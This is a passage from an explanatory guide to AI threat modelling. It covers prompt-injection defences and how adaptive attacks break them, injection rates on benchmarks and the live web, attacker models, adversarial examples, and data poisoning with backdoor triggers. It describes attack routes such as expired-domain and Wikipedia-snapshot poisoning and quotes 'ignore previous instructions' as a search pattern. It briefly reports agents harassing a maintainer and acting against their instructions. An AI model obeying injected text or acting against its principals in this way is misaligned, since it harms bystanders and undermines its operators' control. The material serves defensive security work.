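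Meta applies the same reasoning to other agents. A hypothetical travel assistant needs to search the web and know its customer's details, so it must ask before booking anything. It can also open only web addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones it has built itself, which rules out the trick of putting a password in an image link. A programming agent with access to a company's live systems may act freely but reads only material from authors the company has vetted.

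An agent can also switch pairs during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. Reconnecting it later in the same session would give an attacker a way to get private data out, because everything the agent read on the web, including any injected instructions, is still in its context. Cutting the connection also isn't enough if the agent can still delete or change things on the internal systems.

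Starting a new session separates an agent from earlier untrusted input only if nothing carries over. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday and stores some notes. On Tuesday it reads the notes, searches the inbox and sends mail. Counted separately, neither session has all three properties, but a stranger's text could still have reached Tuesday's session through the notes. To apply the rule properly, a team has to treat notes from an untrusted session as untrusted input.

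Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covers more than data theft, and called it the best practical advice available while no reliable defence exists. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", when "that pairing can still produce harmful results" even if the agent has no private data.

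A stranger could use a research agent that has a browser but no secrets to post abuse, flood a small website with requests or fill in forms in someone else's name. In the AI Security Institute's July tests, agents harassed a project's maintainer without access to anything private, although no outsider had injected instructions. Meta could reply that any system an attacker could damage is a "sensitive system", so these agents would break its rule. But if "sensitive" covers every website an agent could misuse, hardly any agent that can browse and act would satisfy the rule.

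Meta's team accepted the criticism, changed the wording, and described the rule as a minimum for security, not a sufficient level. The original post already listed several limits. An agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes or give false information, and its design can still fail if the user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also expects that the rule won't suit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where constant requests for approval would defeat the purpose.

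### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

If developers could reliably stop injections at the model, nobody would need to give up one of the three properties. Many published defences seemed close to achieving this when first tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had used a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search, and reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to each defence and use a lot of computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

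Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's standard attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

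These figures show that a low score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence would hold up against an attacker who can try again. They don't predict how often a real attack would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with ample resources, to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, and did not measure how much effort it took. They hope that harder tests will lead to reliable defences. Willison doesn't expect any soon, given how completely these twelve failed.

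### Injection rates in 2026

Newer models resist these attacks much better on some tests. Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people had submitted in public competitions and that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against the model with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The comparison leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks would fit those models too well.

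Even a 0.1% success rate can mean many successful attacks, because an attacker doesn't have to keep trying against one victim. Anthropic points out that he can send the same message to a thousand inboxes. At that rate, a message sent to 100,000 people whose agents summarise their mail would work about 100 times.

The same model performed very differently in Anthropic's other tests. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios against earlier models had 200 attempts at each one. The browser test used attacks that professional attackers had developed against an older model, with 10 attempts per scenario. The first figure in each cell is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

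| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Only the attacker changed between the first two rows. Gray Swan had trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. Without safeguards, the attack success rate against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, rose even more, from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a very permissive test, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with each attempt. Still, the 2.68% was a poor guide to how the model would do against a better attacker.

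The system card also shows that an attack may be read by a different model from the one the customer chose. When a filter detects content related to hacking or biology, the request goes from Fable 5.1 to an older model. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack went through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A team that traces its inputs therefore needs to know about these handovers.

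Results also vary with the kind of task. According to February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have been 1 − (1 − 0.178)^10 ≈ 86% after only ten. The gap suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so an operator can't judge how exposed a particular deployment is from an average rate.

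Benchmarks also change as people find new attacks. The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark. On the larger September version, the rate was 4.8%. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, which tests long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the test didn't include the right attack.

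OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. The failure rate for indirect injection, 2.87%, is 287 times the rate for direct injection. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' mail, so a company describing such an agent shouldn't quote only the direct rate. OpenAI's test differs from Anthropic's, so the two companies' figures can't be compared.

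### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Some designs limit what the model can do if it is fooled. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside text. An interpreter, which is separate, ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and tracks where each piece of data came from.

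Suppose the archivist asks the system to send Mrs Okafor the catalogue number of the photograph she wrote about this morning. The program might have four steps: find this morning's message from Mrs Okafor, extract the description of the photograph, look up its catalogue number, and send the number to the address in her donor record. If the message also contains an instruction to send everyone's home address to a stranger, the program won't do it, because it has no such step and the text of a message can't add one.

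A stranger's text can still affect the values the program uses. If the program took the recipient's address from the message, an attacker could supply his own. CaMeL checks rules before each action, such as "never send donor records to an address that came from an outside message". The Frontier Model Forum emphasises that the interpreter enforces these rules without asking a model whether something looks like an attack. The protection therefore depends on how good the rules and the interpreter are, not on how persuasive the attacker is.

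An agent protected by CaMeL can do less. In the CaMeL paper's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks, the protected agent completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for a system without the defence. Tasks are especially hard when the agent can't know the steps until it has read something. "Do whatever the plumber's e-mail asks" gives a stranger control of the plan, so a design that forbids this can't carry out the request as written. CaMeL also can't stop a message from containing lies, so a summary of a false message will still be false.

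Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first real progress after two and a half years of very little. He also likes a simpler measure in the Google paper, a policy engine that checks each action before it happens. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user about purchases between $100 and $500. It might also block email to anyone outside the company if the agent has just read something from a suspicious source. The engine asks for approval only when the stakes justify it, so users are less likely to click "yes" out of habit.

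Both designs require the results of the tracing exercise, because someone has to decide which sources are untrusted and which actions are dangerous before software can separate the two.

### Injections on the live web

Laboratory tests show what attackers could do, while *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examines what people actually put on web pages. It reports a search of 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 web archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". After matches were checked to exclude articles that only discuss the subject, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. An agent that read 1,000 of the archived pages at random would have a 0.8% chance of encountering an injection. However, agents don't browse at random, and some kinds of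 site, such as job listings and shops, had higher rates.

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supplied for publication, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar posts. An agent that visits only sites with reputable owners would therefore still be exposed to some injections.

Khodayari and colleagues collected 15,387 injections in total, with the help of two other search services. More than half were meant to make the AI system produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers. Thousands were meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to make it reveal that it was a machine. About 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by demanding a positive review, and only 13 to extract secrets. Roughly 70% were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so a person checking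 the page would have seen nothing unusual.

The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, and presented each page in four formats. The models obeyed the injections 3.9% of the time when the page was stripped to plain text, and the smallest models did so 8% of the time. The rate was 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML, probably because the code shows that the text was hidden. Converting pages to plain text is a common way to save money, but it removes clues that help a model recognise an injection. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it.

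This test involved only summaries, so it doesn't show how often a full agent would take a harmful action. The search also missed injections written in other languages or with unfamiliar wording, and pages that show the malicious text only to AI agents.

In April 2026, Google reported similar results from its own search of the same archive. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to win customers or efforts to keep AI agents away. The few meant for theft were crude, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects them to increase in number and quality as agents become more useful targets.

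Neither search covered private mail, shared documents or most social media. A criminal who wants one company's data can send his attack to the company's inbox, so he has little reason to put it on a public page where anyone can find it.

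## Who would attack, what would they want, and what could they do?

A list of channels shows who could tamper with what a system reads, but most of those people never will. Any customer could feed the bank's machine a cheque covered in strange marks, but hardly anyone does. To work out whom to worry about, a team describes what its likely attackers want, what they know about the system, and what they can do to it. Engineers then build and test their defences against those attackers. If the team has described the wrong attackers, the system can pass every test and still be easy to attack.

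### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Papernot and colleagues sorted attackers' goals with a classic scheme from computer security. An attack on **integrity** makes the system give a wrong answer that suits the attacker, for example by getting the cheque reader to read £100 as £900. An attack on **availability** keeps other people from getting useful answers. For example, someone could trick a self-driving car into stopping on a motorway, which would also stop the traffic behind it. An attack on **confidentiality** exposes a secret, such as the model's weights or the patient records it learned from.

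An availability attack can disrupt a system without causing wrong answers. For example, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) includes energy-latency attacks, in which someone slows the service for everyone by sending inputs that take unusually long to process. An integrity attack aims to produce either a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted one). With face recognition, a burglar who has to pass as a specific employee needs a targeted attack, which is harder than the untargeted attack needed by a banned gambler who only has to look like somebody else.

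Papers usually use colours to describe how much the attacker knows about the model. The attacker knows almost everything in a white-box (or open-box) attack and almost nothing in a black-box attack, though a black-box attacker may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. For example, the attacker might know the model's design but not its weights. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the access that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would fare in the worst case, but these attacks can also happen outside the laboratory. Companies install models on phones, as Papernot and colleagues point out, and the phone's owner may be able to reverse-engineer the software.

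Capability means what the attacker can change or observe: the training data and its labels, the model, the source code, the inputs at run time, or the answers to queries. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) splits access more finely, into eleven kinds. Its distinction between queries that return a score and those that return only a decision is especially useful.

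A spammer might test messages against a filter. If the filter reports "93% likely to be spam", he can change a word, see the figure fall to 91%, and keep the change. If it reports only "spam", most changes have no visible effect, and he learns little until the result changes. If it accepts every message and quietly discards the spam, he learns nothing unless he can also look in the recipient's inbox.

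### Goals that fit the scheme badly

Some people attack for fun. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "content troll" who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network. Formally this is an integrity attack, but a threat model that expects the troll to give up when an attack costs more than it brings in, as a thief would, will be wrong, because a troll may enjoy the effort and share the trick with friends. The paper also includes tweets from people who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, with pictures such as one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. None of them stood to gain anything from it.

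Other people want a better score. A job applicant who learns that a CV screener gives higher scores for the word "led" can put it in every sentence without lying or breaking into anything. She is a legitimate user, so the operator can't simply block her. It may be hard to say where good presentation ends and cheating begins, but whoever writes the threat model has to decide. This goal is common. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, far more aimed to improve somebody's reputation than to extract secrets.

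The scheme has the most trouble with a harmful service built on someone else's model. Suppose a customer buys ordinary access to a language model and sets up a website that writes convincing letters for fraudsters. The model does what the customer asks, stays available to everyone, and leaks nothing. The victims are people who have never used it. For generative models, NIST added misuse as a further category, as Cisco explains in its summary of the taxonomy. That puts the problem on the list, but the developer still has to recognise it, and a single request for a polite letter about an overdue invoice looks the same from a fraudster as from a plumber. (An agent that acts against its instructions with no outside attacker, as in the tests of summer 2026, doesn't fit the scheme either.)

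People who catalogue attacks run into the same difficulty. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts 12 recorded attacks by goal and lists one goal as "human life", which is not one of the three standard goals.

### An attacker who may only make small changes

Most research on evasion has used a much narrower description of the attacker. He starts with an ordinary input x, whose right answer is y, and adds a change δ to it. He wants the model f to be as wrong as possible, but the change can't be larger than some limit ε:

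maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

L measures how wrong the output is, and ‖δ‖_p is a norm, a way to measure the size of the change. For a picture, the norm with p = ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With p = 0, it is the number of pixels that changed, however much each one did. Researchers then report how often the model is wrong on test inputs after the worst change they could find:

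E[1(f(x + δ) ≠ y)]

The 1(...) equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the average is an error rate.

To find a harmful change, researchers usually compute a gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would increase the error. The fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Papernot and colleagues report that a good classifier of handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images produced this way. An attacker needs the model's weights to compute its gradient exactly, but can sometimes use a copy or a similar model instead.

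The limit on δ lets researchers score millions of altered pictures without asking anyone to look at them, because a small enough change should leave the right answer the same. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to establish the method, also co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, which criticises it. He and his colleagues had meant the method as a toy problem and hoped that solutions to it would work elsewhere, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, they mostly didn't. The best defences trained directly against the norm-bounded attack and did not seem to hold up against other kinds.

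Robustness was hard to measure even in the toy problem, because finding the worst possible δ is computationally intractable in general. A model can look robust because the search for δ was too weak. By 2018, later attacks had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than reported.

### Real attackers are seldom bound to small changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would have to make a change that nobody could notice, and they couldn't find a convincing one. An attacker may benefit from subtlety, but he rarely depends on it. They suggested describing him by what has to survive the change:

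| Limit on the attacker | What he has to achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving | A particular item stays recognisable | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious | The input looks normal to a person who is watching | Banned visitor who disguises himself to get past guards |
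| Content-constrained | The input delivers some payload | Spam or malicious software |
| Unconstrained | Nothing beyond fooling the model | Stolen phone that unlocks with a face |

The pirate can crop the boxing match, put a border around it, or film it off a television. His viewers will notice the difference, but they won't object because they only want to watch the fight.

The most popular example in the research was a stop sign with small alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack needs no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light, and fools every model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to handle missing signs anyway.

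One of their experiments shows how the wrong limit leads to a defence against an attack that nobody would make. As a small stand-in for the website that blocks forbidden pictures, they used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. An attacker could change an image in any way that left the digit recognisable to a person. The researchers tested what was then the best defence, which assumed that an attacker would change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it within that limit.

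The researchers ignored the limit and altered only the background, and the defended model got every picture wrong. They then drew a line across each picture at a random angle and found an error in a median of six tries, using no information about the model's weights, design or training data.

An MNIST picture is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, or 784 pixels in all. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.3, the size of the change with p = 2 is √(784 × 0.3²) = 8.4. A white line one pixel wide across a black background changes 28 pixels by 1, so its size is √28 ≈ 5.3. The line is the smaller change by this measure, but it breaks the limit of 0.3 per pixel, so the defence didn't cover it. The engineers would have protected the website from a faint haze over the whole picture but not from a line drawn across it, and someone who wants to post a forbidden picture has no reason to choose the haze over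 the line.

The protection can even help the attacker. Many of these defences increased the error rate on ordinary inputs, so someone who submits unaltered pictures and hopes for a mistake is more likely to succeed. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3% and tries were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 pictures gets through would rise from 39% to 78%.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point, arguing that the number of errors usually matters less to an attacker than how easy they are to find and repeat. The fast gradient sign method reliably produces errors in most undefended models, even though they are an extremely small share of all possible inputs. His argument seems right for an attacker who has the model or a close copy of it, so it's worth asking who has one. In 2018 there was very little data on that.

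### A survey of what outsiders could reach

From April to July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could submit queries to the respondent's model and see its outputs. In 25.1%, outsiders had no access to the model, its data, its inputs or its outputs. White-box evasion was possible in 4.1% of cases and black-box evasion in 34.6%.

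The papers often assumed a more powerful attacker. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed the attacker controlled 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data that came from public sources as a rough guide to how much an outsider could alter. At most about 10.7% of respondents got 10–30% of their training data from public sources. Most of the others used either no public data or a lot of it.

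Respondents also varied in how many queries they allowed outsiders to make. About 36% allowed none, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% had no limit. Eight of 11 black-box evasion attacks from the literature needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range.

This mismatch is a little less serious than it looks. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows unlimited queries, and the researchers found that 28.8% of respondents allowed at least 100. The mismatch is also less serious for poisoning, since up to 30.3% of respondents took more than 30% of their data from public sources. But an attacker would rarely control all of that data, so the assumption still looks generous to the attacker.

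The 32.8% figure is much less certain because 68 people, 25.1% of the sample, skipped at least one of the four questions about access. The true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 32.8%, if none of them let outsiders query a model and see its outputs, to 57.9%, if all of them did. It was about 44% among those who answered all four questions, but people with something to hide may have been more likely to skip them. Most respondents were in Europe or North America, and the researchers found them through personal contacts, social media and online groups.

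The answers are also self-reported, so they record only the access that respondents knew about. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. For example, OpenAI might well have said no in June 2026 if someone had asked whether its test sandboxes had internet access.

There doesn't seem to be a newer survey that asks the same questions on a similar scale, and this one is best read as a record of 2023. The recruiters turned away people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and few companies then had agents that read email from strangers. Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no significant correlation with how much access they gave outsiders, and this finding may have lasted better. The researchers suggest that access may depend instead on the business model or the type of application. If so, a team can't infer its exposure from the skill of its engineers.

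### What recorded attackers did

Access shows only what an attacker could do. At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) checked this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real incident that involved gradients. They also carried out the study of a commercial phishing detector that attackers had fooled by crude means. Most of the pages that confused the detector were unlike anything in its training data.

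The systems these attackers face also differ from those in papers. Apruzzese and colleagues found that spam on Facebook has to pass several layers of checks, some of which don't use machine learning. The first layers block anyone who sends a lot of queries, and only a few messages reach the deep-learning model at the end. The verdict combines several layers and comes after a delay, so spammers can't easily tell which layer caught them, and a gradient for the last model would be of little use to them.

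Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. A criminal who has to pay his staff might prefer the approach that was ready first. Apruzzese and colleagues also read 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

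The evidence hadn't changed much by May 2026, at least for systems that detect network intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against such a system. Outsiders can't see these models' gradients and can rarely query them, while simple blind changes to the traffic require neither gradients nor queries. The paper argues for doing without resource-intensive defences, and this observation helps its case. It also doesn't consider insiders, who may be able to read the model.

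Gradient-based tests can still be informative about attackers who guess. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best, and repeat. This attacker would be looking for the same weak spots as someone with the gradient, but less efficiently. A gradient search can therefore show that a weakness exists, but not that anyone would make the effort to find it.

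### Few recorded attacks may not mean few attacks

Foundjem and colleagues assembled 93 attack scenarios that they call real-world, but 55 came from research papers. Another 26 came from ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems run by the MITRE Corporation, and some of those were exercises. In one, Microsoft staff attacked a Microsoft service. In another, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks fooled a detector to see whether it was possible.

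The remaining 12 came from the AI Incident Database. A keyword search returned 254 attacks, of which 18 matched a known technique, and removing duplicates left 12. Even these need care, because in the paper's worked example, an alleged app for spreading propaganda in India called Tek Fog, AI would have been the attacker's tool rather than the target. For six of the 12, the table omits how much the attacker knew.

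A language model extracted much of the paper's data, and the paper contains some contradictions. It describes the software flaw CVE-2024-3099 in one place as a problem with duplicate names in a model registry and in another as an attack that swaps words for synonyms. The collection is useful for finding examples, but it can't show how common each kind of attack is.

An attack gets into a database like this only if someone notices it, recognises it as deliberate, and makes it public. If each of these steps had a 50% chance, 12 records would correspond to about 12 ÷ 0.5³ = 96 attacks. If each had a 20% chance, there would have been about 1,500. Nobody knows the real chances, and for attacks on machine learning, noticing the attack is often the hardest step, because a wrong output may look like any other output.

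The evidence about gradients has a similar gap. The phishing study covered only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it could have missed pages that an attacker had optimised well enough for the detector to confidently classify them as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

A database also counts each campaign once, however many attempts it involved. All the attempts to fool ID.me's face checks could easily be a single entry. So the record supports the modest claim that attackers often use simple methods and that those methods often work, but not the claim that attacks are rare.

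### Cheap AI help makes skill a poor assumption

Threat models often rank attackers by skill, from amateurs to governments. Much of the evidence above depends on skill being scarce. For example, subtly altering a stop sign to fool an AI system takes expertise, so vandals knock signs over instead, which takes none. By 2026, an attacker could hand much of the skilled work to an AI agent. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that nobody at the company knew about, without a human hacker guiding them.

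In the simplest model, an attack is worth making if

pV > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth, and C is the cost. Suppose a small shop's fraud filter would take an expert 40 hours to defeat, at $100 an hour. If the attack had a 50% chance of bringing in $3,000, a criminal would spend $4,000 to gain $1,500 on average, so he wouldn't bother. If an agent could do the same work for $60, he would make an average profit of $1,440 and could move on to the next shop. Many small systems have been safe mainly because nobody skilled thought they were worth the time, and they have the most to lose from this change.

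Attacks may also need less information. Foundjem and colleagues describe a technique in which the attacker improves an attack step by step, using the model's own comparisons between versions of it. The technique needs only text replies, so hiding the model's scores wouldn't prevent it.

Even so, criminals may not start to compute gradients, because AI makes simple attacks easier too. An attacker who can get through by cropping a picture will probably keep doing that, only faster and with more variations. But a record that ends in 2024 is weak evidence of what attackers will do once expertise is very easy to get.

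AI can't supply everything an attacker needs. An agent can't query a filter that only staff can reach, hold a mask up to a camera, or make a worthless target valuable. A team writing a threat model in late 2026 would therefore do better to assume the attacker is skilled and focus on what he can reach, how often he can try, and what success is worth to him.

For the website that blocks forbidden pictures, the description might read: "Trolls want to get any forbidden picture onto the site. It can be damaged in any way as long as people can still recognise it. The trolls know nothing about our classifier, but they can see within seconds whether an upload has worked. They can open new accounts for free, and they have software that can produce a thousand variations overnight." An engineer who reads this will probably start with the free accounts and the quick feedback on uploads, whereas one who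 reads "the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.3" will start by retraining the model.

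## What does the system depend on upstream?

An attacker who can't reach a system's inputs may be able to change something that went into building it. Before the museum opened its donation page, nobody outside could submit a photograph, but outsiders had already trained its classifier, written the software that runs it and labelled its training pictures. An upstream inventory lists all such dependencies. For each entry, the team asks who can change it, how anyone would notice a change, and whether the system can go back to an earlier version.

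Suppose the museum now runs a classifier, a small model that writes captions, and the archivist's assistant. Its inventory might look like this:

| Dependency | Who can change it | How a change would show | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures from the web | Whoever owns each web address | The file no longer matches its stored hash | Use a private copy |
| Labels | The labelling firm and its staff | Two people label the same sample and disagree | Remove one person's labels and retrain |
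| Pre-trained model | Its publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account | Hash of the file; tests before each update | Reload the old file |
| Teacher model | The company that runs it | Answers to a fixed set of prompts change | Discard its later outputs and retrain |
| Software packages | Their maintainers, or anyone with the maintainers' passwords | Version numbers and hashes | Reinstall the old version |
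| Tool server | The company that runs it | Its descriptions or answers change | Disconnect it |
| Hosting | The provider's administrators | Access logs, if the provider shares them | Move to another host from a backup |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters a single pixel, the code will be different.

A teacher model is one whose outputs another model learns from. The museum paid for a large commercial model to write 20,000 captions, then trained its own captioning model on them. The museum has no copy of the teacher, and the company that runs the teacher may update it without notice. The museum should therefore store the teacher's name, the date and the prompt with each caption, so that it can later find any that a faulty version wrote.

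A tool server is another company's computer that an agent calls, for example to look up a map. A museum that uses such an agent can't restore an old version of the server, because that version exists only on the other company's machines. Services inside an organisation also belong in the inventory of dependencies, as OpenAI's package service showed.

Undoing a bad change is harder with training data than with software. If staff delete a poisoned picture from the store, its effect on the model remains until they retrain the model or load a version from before the picture arrived. Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team that found a problem in its data could trace it to the point where it entered the dataset. Suppose the museum trained on 50,000 pictures from five suppliers and learns that one of them sent 2,000 bad ones in March. If each picture is labeled with its supplier and date, staff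 can remove those 2,000 and retrain. Otherwise, somebody has to look through all 50,000, which would take about 139 hours at ten seconds each.

The same list includes the questions of whether a data supplier could tell its customers about a break-in, and how the team would attack its own sources if it wanted to harm a competitor. In one of Microsoft's examples, a company trains on oil prices from a trusted website, and an attacker breaks into the website and changes the figures. Nothing on the company's side has changed, so it would have to check the figures to notice.

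### Getting poisoned data into a training set

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker had already altered the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could do so. Large image datasets often contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone can buy one of these domains and serve a different image, which the dataset will still pair with the original caption.

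An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million listed images, for $60 a year. In a local simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images at addresses that would have cost $1,000 in total, then trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted 60% of the time. The researchers also bought some expired domain names that appeared in ten datasets and counted requests for the images without serving any. In six months, they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

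Carlini and colleagues described a different way to poison training data, through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but many language models are trained on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia took on a published schedule and in a predictable order. An attacker could edit a page just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after a volunteer reversed it. The researchers estimated from past edits that this could have worked for 6.5% of English articles, though blocked accounts and limits on editing would have lowered the figure.

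Both routes have partial remedies. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Publishers can include a hash of every picture in a dataset, and they did so for six of the datasets after the researchers contacted them. But a picture's hash also changes when a website resizes the picture. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who discarded every picture that didn't match would have lost 62% of them, probably almost all harmless.

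An attacker can also write on pages that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these gives

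0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Skipping pages without comments would cut that to about 6,300, if the sites accept what the attacker posts. Graf and colleagues didn't test that on real sites, to avoid harming them, and spam protection may stop many attempts. They also found that text in automated advertisements almost never reaches training data, because it isn't in the version of the page that crawlers save.

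### A fixed share or a fixed number?

Whether 250 pages would be enough depends on how poisoning scales. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If a model trains on T tokens and the average poisoned document has L tokens, a share s requires

n = s × T / L

documents, so the attacker's work grows with the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers a model learns), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Including variations in the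 amount of clean data and three repeats of each set-up, the researchers trained 72 models.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two ways of counting compare as follows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | Documents that were enough | Their share of the data |
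|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 250 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 250 | 0.00016% |

The old assumption, that an attacker must plant more documents as the training dataset grows, overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 600 for the largest model. It also implied that bigger models were safer, because nobody could plant millions of documents unnoticed. If the number needed stays fixed at 250, a bigger dataset helps the attacker, because it includes more of the web and so offers more places to plant them.

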